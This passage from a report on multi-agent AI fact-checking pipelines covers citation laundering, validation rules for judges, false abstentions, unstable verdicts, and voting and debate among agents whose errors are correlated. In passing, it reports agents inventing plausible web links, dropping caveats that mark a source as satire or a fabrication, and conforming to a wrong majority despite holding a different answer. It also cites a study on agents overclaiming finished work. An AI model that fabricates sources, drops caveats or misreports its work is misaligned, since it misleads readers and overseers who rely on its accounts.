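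Rao and colleagues suggest that errors build up over the steps, and that an agent may blend the addresses of pages it has read into a plausible new one. They could not see inside the products to check. For the larger set of links, they report only the total share that were dead, which was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones.

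Invented links are the easiest bad citations to fix. When Rao and colleagues let the three models test their own links with an automatic checker, dead links fell below 1%. But a working link to an irrelevant page would pass that test, as would one to the bixonimania preprint.

### How agents launder evidence for each other

Laundering can also happen inside one pipeline, without any journal. Imagine that in 2025 somebody asks a pipeline whether blue light causes bixonimania:

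1. The search agent returns the passage of the preprint that best matches the question. The admission that the paper is made up is in another passage, which says nothing about blue light and so ranks low.
2. A summarising agent writes, "A 2024 trial linked bixonimania to blue light." The name of the preprint server has gone, along with its notice that the paper is not peer-reviewed.
3. A third agent combines this summary with the sentence from Cureus and attaches the link to the journal, as the more respectable of the two.
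4. The judge receives one confident sentence with a link to a medical journal, and returns *supported*.

Each agent in this example makes a small cut or a reasonable-looking choice but invents nothing, and each relies on the text it receives without opening the page. The design that Lin and colleagues tested has the same weakness, because its judge reads a summary instead of the web text.

Once an agent drops a caveat, later agents that see only the shortened text can't restore it. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the chance that it survives three rewrites is 0.9³, or 73%, and the chance that it survives five is 59%. The 90% figure is invented, and none of the studies above measured how often agents drop caveats. Some caveats do survive. When Qwen3 8B summarised the document about Sean Connery's letter for HerO 2, it kept the word "satirical".

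An agent can also attach the wrong source to a correct statement. In one of its source lists on bixonimania, Lenz gives the title of Nature's report but attributes it to a bioethics institute at Johns Hopkins University and dates it September 2024. Nature published the report in April 2026. The institute may have posted a link to it, but the list doesn't show that Nature did the reporting, so a later agent could count Nature and Johns Hopkins as two sources.

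A pipeline can miss a retraction. The notice from Cureus is a separate document with its own address and doesn't contain the word "bixonimania", so a keyword search for the disease could find the paper and miss the notice. A pipeline with a memory, such as MERMAID, could also keep using a passage it stored before the retraction.

The simplest safeguard is to pass along the original passage with every summary, including its web address, date and document type. The judge can then open the page when the verdict depends on it. Opening the page would not have been enough here, because in 2025 the Cureus paper did contain the sentence about bixonimania exactly as quoted. The judge would also have had to follow the reference to the preprint and read as far as the methods section.

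## Judging the evidence and checking the verdict

The judge usually works only with what earlier agents have passed along. In the pipeline that Pavlíček and colleagues audited in November 2026, it receives the claim and at most eight passages, with a limit of 16,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. It then fills in a form with these parts:

- a verdict
- for each passage, a stance (such as supporting or refuting the claim) and a confidence from 0 to 1
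- the passages it relies on
- how much of the claim the evidence covers
- a justification in prose

For the Connery claim, a good reply would label the passage about Scoopertino as refuting, with a confidence of perhaps 0.9, cite that passage, and give the verdict *refuted*. This format is useful because an ordinary program can compare the parts of the reply without interpreting the claim.

### Rules that can overrule the judge

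The audited pipeline applies four validation rules to the form:

1. *Stance.* A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
2. *Coverage.* A verdict of supported needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. *Conflict.* If the judge marked passages in opposite directions, the verdict must be conflicting evidence, and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
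4. *Attribution.* If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

If a reply breaks a rule, the program changes the verdict to not enough evidence. Designers add such rules because a model can write a fluent verdict that isn't based on any passage, which a reader has no way to check. But the first three rules test only whether the form is consistent. A judge that took Scoopertino's article for genuine reporting could mark it as supporting, cite it and satisfy every rule.

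The rules can also replace one wrong verdict with another. One claim in the audit was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then put *supported* in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to *not enough evidence*, which was also wrong.

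The same contradiction appeared in five claims. In each, a rule that derived the verdict from the judge's own stances would have given the right answer. The existing rule did stop the pipeline from calling five false claims supported.

### Following the evidence from pool to verdict

Labor Day would count as a success on a retrieval score and a failure on an accuracy score, but neither score would show where the error occurred. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore saved the output of every stage. They checked whether the reference evidence was in the evidence pool, whether the search found it and whether it reached the judge, then compared the verdicts before and after the rules were applied.

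The team tested 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The FEVER 2.0 claims were written to trip up fact-checking programs. One open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did all the judging and directed the searches. The team checked every claim against both small and full pools of evidence. The small pools held only evidence picked out by annotators: about 50 passages each for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and the annotators' own questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full pools held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 72,768 archived web documents.

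With the small pools, a single search returned all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. The table shows where the pipeline lost the evidence for those of the 228 claims it got wrong.

| What happened to the reference evidence | Errors, small pools | Errors, full pools |
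|---|---|---|
| It was not all in the pool | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but some did not reach the judge | 2 | 3 |
| It all reached the judge, and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| A technical failure ended the check | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The most common error with the small pools was false abstention. The pipeline abstained on 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of the 33, and the rules forced an abstention on the other 18.

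In its own 15 abstentions, the judge seems to have required stricter proof than the annotators did. It did not accept a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as proof that the film wasn't horror, which is defensible, since a film can be both. Four cases needed a small step of reasoning, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage. In four others, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not address the event itself. A pipeline like this could trace the Connery letter to Scoopertino, identify the site as satire and still abstain.

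The attribution rule caused eight of the other 18, partly because it is triggered by words on a list. It triggered a review of the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program treated "states" as a verb. The rule also withheld two correct refutations that relied on the claims' satirical origin.

Over all 293 claims, the rules removed ten right verdicts and 14 wrong ones. They replaced only five of the wrong verdicts with the right label, so accuracy fell, and on AVeriTeC the number of correct verdicts dropped from 71 to 65. They replaced the other nine with abstentions, which don't raise accuracy, although most readers would be better off with an abstention than a wrong verdict. The attribution rule removed seven of the ten right verdicts and the conflict rule removed none, so it seems sensible to fix the attribution rule's trigger and keep the rest.

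Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the audit. They had used all 293 claims while developing the system and had read its errors on many of them, so the accuracies don't predict results on new claims. Each dataset has only about 100 claims. Claude proposed the finer categories of false abstention, and nobody checked them independently, though the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. "Complete" evidence means everything the annotators recorded, so their label could still be disputed.

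### When the evidence is harder to find

The single search's accuracy fell by between 17 and 29 points after the switch to the full pools, to 62.0% on FEVER, 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and 36.0% on AVeriTeC.

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the pipeline did about as well searching all of Wikipedia as it had with the small pools on claims with reference evidence. Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough evidence", where correct abstentions fell from 49 to 14. Abstaining had been easy for 39 of those claims because the small pools contained nothing on their subject. Wikipedia has pages on almost any subject, and when the judge was given a page on the right subject, it usually ruled for or against the claim. The team did not check those rulings by hand, so some may have been justified.

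In AVeriTeC, by contrast, only 39 of the 99 claims whose annotators cited web pages had all those pages in the full pool, and the judge received all the cited pages for just six. The judge also read raw web text instead of the annotators' tidy answers, so the 29-point drop reflects both the missing pages and the change in format. Poor retrieval is clearly a large part of the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* likewise reports gains of 14 to 22 points when annotated evidence replaces retrieved evidence.

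More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. Two adaptive designs, one that asks for missing facts and one that works through a list of questions, scored within three points of the single search. An agent that chose its own search tools made eight to eleven model calls per claim. It scored 4 points higher than the single search on FEVER, 6 higher on AVeriTeC and 5 lower on FEVER 2.0, but all of these differences could be due to chance. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the team had not used before, the agent scored 1.5 points lower. In a later run under steadier conditions, the design that asks for missing facts gained one to four points, far less than the loss from using the full pools.

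The agent gave the judge complete reference evidence for fewer claims than the single search did. This may be because a 9-billion-parameter model is a poor investigator, but the audit did not test larger models in that role.

### Ten judges with the same evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested larger models as judges. For each of the 293 claims, they gave the same passages to ten open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. The pipeline abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted with every judge, from 17 with Qwen 3.5 9B to 82 with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. With the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, it abstained on 28. The judges caused 391 of the 476 abstentions, and the rules caused the other 85.

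At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims. The team did not trace the reference evidence in this test, so those claims may have been hard or their evidence may have been thin. The Labor Day contradiction also recurred. In 27 cases across eight judges, the verdict contradicted every passage stance that the judge had marked with confidence. The stances were right in 19 of those cases.

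The rules gained four correct verdicts for Qwen 3.5 9B but lost 15 for Muse Glimmer 30B, which often rated coverage as low for claims it had correctly labeled as supported. This test left out the attribution rule, so even the simpler rules need retesting whenever a designer changes the model.

### The same request, a different verdict

A judge can also give a different verdict when a check is repeated. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single search twice with the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, at zero. With the small pools, the judge received 293 identical requests and changed its verdict on 20. With the full pools, it changed 32. Total accuracy hardly moved, because about as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With the full pools, 151 verdicts were correct on the first run and 152 on the second, but somebody checking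 a single claim had about a one in nine chance of getting a different verdict the second time.

The cause is uncertain. The server had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour, and when one loaded copy answered everything, two runs over the 714 new claims gave identical replies. Commercial models also vary at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as graders in repeated trials and found flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rounding and the way servers batch requests probably cause this variation.

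Newer models may give more consistent verdicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of them. It was judging whether other agents had admitted leaving work unfinished, so the figure may not apply to fact-checking.

Changes to the input that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the passages, can also change the verdict. In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen 3.5 9B the same passages in five different orders. The model gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 of 300 claims.

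A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three models on 84 false claims that misrepresent real scientific studies. With a detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on each claim in all three runs, but it called at most 45% of the claims incorrect. GPT-5, given the full studies, called 33% incorrect with a short prompt and 75% with the detailed one. Repeating a check measures random variation but doesn't reveal an error that the prompt produces every time.

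### When abstention is correct, and why systems handle it badly

A correct abstention can be out of date within hours, for instance on a claim about an explosion earlier that day. Searching again later may settle such a claim, but it may not help when the evidence conflicts, because the judge already has material on both sides.

Automated systems do very badly on both kinds of claim. Seven teams entered the 2025 AVeriTeC contest with pipelines built on small open models, and none scored above 0.1 out of 1 on either kind, according to Pavlíček and colleagues.

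Part of the reason is that both classes are rare. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 1,000 claims, of which 4.2% are labelled not enough evidence and 1.7% conflicting evidence. A system that never used either label would lose at most 5.9 points of accuracy. Scoring well on such rare classes is hard. A system that caught 9 of the 17 conflicting claims but wrongly gave that label to just 5% of the others (49 claims) would have an F1 of only 0.24 for the class. Rarity also makes training harder. Fewer than 7% of the claims in *AVeriTeC*'s training data have the conflicting label, and *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports that a classifier built specially to detect them failed to learn the task.

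The labels are open to argument. One example from Akhtar and colleagues is a politician's claim in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence lists emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, followed by an estimated 3.4% rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The official verdict is "conflicting evidence". Yet even if all emissions had risen by 3.4%, the 2018 total would still have been 9% below 2007, so a judge could reasonably answer "supported".

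For each claim in the test set, a second annotator chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If it differed from the first annotator's verdict, other annotators tried again, and the organisers dropped the claim if there was still disagreement. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it may remove many of the claims on which reasonable people differ.

Judges also tend to pick a side when they shouldn't. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four newer models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled conflicting, along with the complete annotated evidence. They returned supported or refuted on the following shares:

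| Judge | Verdicts of supported or refuted on conflicting claims |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

The prompt explained the conflicting label in detail and gave three worked examples. The shares rose to between 59% and 64% with a neutral prompt that only named the four labels. The detailed prompt also produced fewer false reports of conflict, so it is an easy improvement. However, a low share does not always indicate good judgement, because Mistral Small 4 also labelled 18% of the one-sided claims as conflicting.

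The judges had often detected the conflict. Xu showed each model the same evidence again, without its earlier verdict, and asked only whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. For claims on which they had rightly picked a side, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The question did not work reliably for the other two models.

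Xu turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down to a minimum, so they might do better with more of it. Xu also began an independent human review of the labels but did not finish it, and some of the "errors" may be as arguable as the one about emissions.

Judges can err both by abstaining when the evidence settles a claim and by giving a verdict when it doesn't. In the companion study, Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a firm verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger Qwen 3.5 27B did so on 21. The larger model was also more cautious when the evidence was good. One claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. A passage reported eight-month sentences for a pair who had thrown bacon at a man, but the 27B model abstained because the passage did not name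 them.

### What a false abstention costs

A false abstention leaves work for a person, or leaves a rumour unanswered. A false verdict misleads whoever reads it, and other pages can then cite it. If a wrong verdict costs W, an abstention costs A and the judge's verdict has probability p of being right, then giving the verdict costs (1 − p) × W on average. The pipeline should therefore give a verdict only when:

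p > 1 − A ÷ W

If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as an abstention, the pipeline should give a verdict only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. But the judge's stated confidence may be a poor guide to that probability. In Xu's study, a panel of three older models labelled the claim that face masks cause hypoxia "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96, although the evidence included a qualification about patients with lung disease and the official label was "conflicting".

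Ordinary accuracy gives a false abstention and a false verdict the same penalty. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, reports two further measures alongside it:

- Coverage = claims answered ÷ all claims
- Selective accuracy = right answers ÷ claims answered

Yang tested an agent running on GPT-5.4 on 95 claims, each either true or false. It abstained on six and got 87 of the other 89 right, so its accuracy was 91.6% across all the claims and 97.8% on those it judged (its selective accuracy). The same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain got 93 of the 95 right. Both made two errors, so the agent's six abstentions created work for human reviewers without reducing the number of wrong verdicts.

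Abstaining achieved more in the companion study by Pavlíček and colleagues, where the judges made many more errors:

| Judge | Right | Wrong verdicts | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 28 | 113 |

The few remaining replies were technical failures. The smaller model was ten points more accurate, but the larger one made 22 fewer wrong verdicts and 53 more false abstentions. The larger model is therefore the better choice if a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false abstention, which is almost certainly the case for a newsroom that publishes verdicts under its own name.

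## Votes and debates among agents that share errors

Since a single judge can change its verdict from one run to the next, many designers ask several agents and combine their answers. They do this in five main ways:

- *Majority vote.* Each agent gives its own verdict, and the most common one wins.
- *Weighted vote.* Some votes count for more, usually because the agent has a better record or reports more confidence.
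- *Debate.* Agents read each other's arguments and reply over several rounds, and then a moderator or a vote settles the verdict.
- *Critic and reviser.* One agent drafts an answer, another looks for faults in it, and the first rewrites it.
- *Argument graph.* Agents list arguments for and against the claim and score them, and a formula turns the scores into a strength for the claim.

### One debate, round by round

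*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DebateCV, a system of two debaters and a moderator modelled on the sessions in which PolitiFact's staff challenge each other's ratings. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Daniel Andrews, then premier of Victoria, Australia, sold water rights to China.

1. The program gives all three agents the claim and the same evidence, and assigns each debater a side.
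2. The affirmative debater opens, citing evidence with web addresses. Here it argued that Andrews had encouraged foreign ownership and that China holds large water entitlements.
3. The negative debater replies. It said that Andrews had promoted business cooperation, and that Chinese ownership doesn't show he approved any sale.
4. The moderator summarises what the round added, notes what evidence is missing, and decides whether to continue. It stops the debate if the two sides are only repeating themselves.
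5. In a further round, each debater answers the other's latest argument. If the debate is still going after three rounds, the moderator has to rule.

The moderator found that both sides relied on inference, and it returned *not enough evidence*, which matched the official verdict. A single model and a vote of three had both labeled the claim *refuted*.

The debate format forces one agent to argue the side that a single judge might neglect. But the debaters share one set of evidence, which their instructions describe as "credible". If that evidence included JoBlo's report of the Connery letter, the negative debater would have to attack a source that its own prompt had described as credible.

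### What one shared page does to a vote

Suppose five agents judge claims that are either true or false, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The group is right about 94% of the time, far more often than any of its members, and adding agents would bring it closer to 100%.

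*Correlated errors* are errors that several agents make on the same claims because they share a model, training data or evidence. Suppose that all five agents rely on the same false page for 10% of claims and get the verdict wrong, while the group's accuracy on the other 90% stays at 94.2%. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.942, or about 85%, and adding more agents that rely on the same page cannot raise it above 90%.

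The shared page reduces the reliability of agreement even more. The table shows how often the majority is wrong for each possible split of the five votes.

| Split | Wrong, independent errors | Wrong, shared false page on 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 20% |

When agents might all be relying on the same false page, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a 3 to 2 split, because even one dissent shows that they weren't all relying on it. A pipeline that reports unanimity as high confidence would therefore rate the less reliable verdict higher.

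A standard formula converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between the errors of two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With five agents and r = 0.5, the effective number is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Adding more agents at the same r never raises it above 1 ÷ r, which is 2 in this case. In the shared-page example, r is about 0.29 and the effective number for five agents is about 2.3.

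The formula describes how noisy the average vote is but doesn't directly give its accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit on accuracy from a model in which a hidden common factor makes agents err together. If each agent is 80% accurate and their tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5 because of this factor, even an unlimited number of agents would get about 12% of claims wrong.

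### How alike the errors of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

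Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a test where 15 small models estimated quantities. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so faulty answers weren't the main cause of error in that test.

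Kohli (2026) ran the closest test to a judge's work in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

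The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A panel whose members were equally accurate but made independent errors would have been right on about 94%. The members agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although nobody could have picked that member without knowing the answers.

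Weighting the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so it is debatable whether some answers count as errors, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

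In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science that every model got wrong. Choosing among the models' answers can't help with such questions. The correlation between pairs of models understated how common they were by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so a low average correlation doesn't rule out a group of claims that every agent gets wrong.

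These tests used questions or sentence pairs and involved no searching. Agents in a pipeline often share evidence too, which probably makes their errors more alike.

### Whether debate beats a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote taken before the agents saw each other's answers with one taken after they debated. The agents were five copies of a small model, and the results are averaged over seven sets of questions. The last column gives the best of nine debate designs.

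| Model | One agent | Vote before debate | Vote after best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from having several agents. Qwen's debates scored furthest below the vote in arithmetic and school mathematics. On medical and common-sense questions, which are closer to fact-checking, they scored up to three points above the vote, while Llama's debates scored below it on both.

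Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. An agent's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one. In each round, the agent sees five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If the other agents start with the same mix, it adds an average of three right balls and two wrong ones in the first round. The urn then holds nine right balls and six wrong ones, so the agent's belief in the right answer is still 60%. Individual debates drift towards the right or wrong answer, but the average belief across debates stays the same.

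The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them, and most of the replies challenge this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate helps on average if agents report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can teach agents to criticise answers in a way that favours the truth. *When Debate Helps* (2026) finds that debate works when a minority has the right answer and the process can recognise it. Some claims fit that description well. For example, if one agent discovers that Scoopertino publishes invented stories, this should persuade the others, however many of them disagreed at first.

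Debate also uses more computing than a vote, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds, which produces nine answers, did no better than a vote over nine independent answers, and did 2.3 points worse on common-sense questions.

Stronger models may gain even less from extra agents. *PACE* (2026) describes a study of 260 set-ups with tools, in which adding agents helped less as the score of a single agent working alone rose, and made results worse once that score passed about 45%. It also cites a comparison in which agents seeking consensus used two to three times as much text as one model correcting itself but were no more accurate. That favours the critic-and-reviser design, at least on the amount of text used.

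### Four systems against their simplest baselines

In a test by He and colleagues on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, DebateCV was right on 57.4% with retrieved evidence and no special training. A vote of three GPT-4o agents was right on 54.4%, and one GPT-4o agent on 52.2%. DebateCV was cheaper than the vote because its debaters ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The published cost of 2.1 cents a claim seems to count the moderator's input twice. The token counts imply about 1.3 cents, compared with 2.8 for the vote and 0.6 for one agent.

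Training the moderator on simulated debates raised accuracy to 72.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary training without debate raised the same model's accuracy from 45.6% to 70.2%, so debate added less than two points. The trained debate system had its largest lead over the trained single model, 7.4 points, when neither had any evidence. Its moderator may have learned which verdicts are common in AVeriTeC as well as how to weigh an argument.

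*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, ICWSM 2026) presents CARP, which has a support team and a refutation team. Each team's agents run on two different models. The teams examine the evidence separately, read each other's statements and may change their minds, and then a neutral moderator rules. CARP has only two verdicts and counts unproven claims as refuted.

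CARP does not include a plain vote as a baseline, so the best comparison is with the same pipeline without the agent teams. Removing the teams lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 to 3.2 points on claims written from Wikipedia. Removing the step that clarifies sub-claims lowered it more, by 2.7 to 5.2 points. All the results come from single runs. The pipeline also uses a lot of computation for a gain of a few points, with about 46 model calls for a claim that needs three documents.

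Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST Agents*, use a weighted vote among four personas, such as a "Strict Legalist" who prefers official sources and a "Causal Skeptic". The weights work like this:

- trust = 0.4 × retrieval score + 0.4 × confidence + 0.2 if the agent ran without error
- weight = trust × confidence

All four personas read the same evidence, so they have the same retrieval score. Unless one of them crashes, their votes differ in weight only because of their stated confidence, which counts twice in the weight. With a retrieval score of 0.5, a persona with a confidence of 0.9 has a weight of 0.68 and outvotes two personas with a confidence of 0.5, which have a weight of 0.30 each.

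On LIAR, a set of political claims, this pipeline abstained about 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 49.5% if abstentions count as "false" and 52.0% if they count as "true". GPT-4.1-nano answering without evidence scored higher, at 58.0%. Gaddam and colleagues acknowledge that forcing abstentions into a true-or-false test is unfair to a cautious system, but a checker that abstains on four claims in five isn't much use. Their simpler pipeline with one verifier abstained less (about 70%) with nearly the same accuracy.

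The argument graphs of Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, come from the AAMAS conference. Each agent builds a tree with the claim at the top, arguments for and against below it, and a score from 0 to 1 for each. When the arguments for the claim are stronger than those against, the calculation is:

- support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …, and likewise for attack
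- strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

Before calculating a claim's strength, a program merges arguments from different agents if they have similar meanings and the same role in the tree. This is useful when sources repeat each other. Suppose two agents both cite a retelling of the Connery story, each scoring it 0.6, and the claim starts at 0.5 with nothing against it. The two arguments raise the claim's strength to 0.92 if counted separately, but only to 0.80 if merged. However, grouping by meaning may also merge arguments from independent sources that agree.

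Gorur and colleagues tested the graphs on forecasts of future events, where an agent can't look up the answer. Their published tables pair Llama 3 8B with each of four other small models. In the simplest setting, with one argument on each side, averaged scores and a starting strength of 0.5, a pair beat its better member in only one of 24 comparisons, by one point. When the models set the starting strength themselves, some pairs beat both members, by up to nine points. Gorur and colleagues report further gains in some three-agent combinations.

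| System | Test | Simplest baseline | Combined agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebateCV, untrained, GPT-4o moderator | AVeriTeC, accuracy | 52.2%, one GPT-4o | 57.4% |
| DebateCV, trained, Llama 3.1 8B moderator | AVeriTeC, accuracy | 70.2%, one trained Llama | 72.0% |
| CARP, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B | Claims needing two documents, macro-F1 | 72.4, no teams | 74.6 |
| TRUST Agents, small models | LIAR, accuracy | 58.0%, GPT-4.1-nano | 49.5% or 52.0% |
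| Argument graphs, pairs with Llama 3 8B | Metaculus forecasts, accuracy | 81%, Llama 3 8B alone | 61% to 68% |

The results in the argument-graph row come from the simplest setting, without retrieved news. All these systems ran on small or older models, and the comparison in *PACE* suggests that stronger models would benefit less.

### How agents give way to a majority

In psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, people went along with a unanimous wrong majority about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the experiment by showing a model the same wrong answer from seven earlier participants before it answers.

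A debate can create the same pressure by accident. After the first round, the program adds the other agents' verdicts to each agent's prompt. An agent that has traced the Connery letter to Scoopertino may see four verdicts of *supported*, with no sign that all four agents read the same article. If it changes its verdict to match, the vote goes from 4–1 to 5–0. The result then looks more certain without any new evidence, and a human reviewer no longer sees the dissent.

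An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still internally favor its original one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after they had given in to a unanimous majority, and found that they still represented a fact behind their original answer. How often they gave in depended heavily on the prompt. Hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the rate for Qwen3.5 4B from 8% to 89%.

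Following the majority helps when the majority is right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) uses a group puzzle to separate these cases from those where the majority is wrong, and finds that a single switch to a worse majority answer can cancel the benefit of discussion.

Moderators can also defer to debaters. DebateCV's untrained Llama moderator often avoided contradicting either debater by choosing a neutral verdict. It returned *conflicting evidence* on 26.2% of the claims that didn't have that label, compared with 12.6% for the same model judging alone. Training the moderator cut its rate to 1.5%.

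### What the remedies achieve

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes one vote per model family, which works if errors are much more alike within families than between them. In Kohli's panel, the difference was small (0.44 within families and 0.39 between them), and the two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of independent votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

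It is better to choose models whose errors differ in tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were mostly small. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, for example, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100.

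Mixing models may matter more in a debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while same-model teams overturned 42.9%. In CARP, adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o raised macro-F1 by 0.6 to 1.3 points when the agents could search Wikipedia, but required about 50% more calls. Without evidence, the mixed team scored three to four points lower than GPT-4o alone.

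Separate searches address a shared false page more directly. Suppose each of the five agents in the earlier example does its own search and has an independent 10% chance of relying on a false page. The group's accuracy rises only from 85% to 86%, but a unanimous verdict is now wrong less than 1% of the time instead of 25%.

There is little evidence that giving agents different sources helps in practice. Gorur and colleagues report their most significant gains from agents that used different sources, The New York Times and The Guardian. However, the arguments drawn from the two newspapers overlapped heavily, and the agents were forecasting, which differs from checking a past event. Since agents may also share a search engine, a pipeline should compare what they read before it treats their votes as independent.

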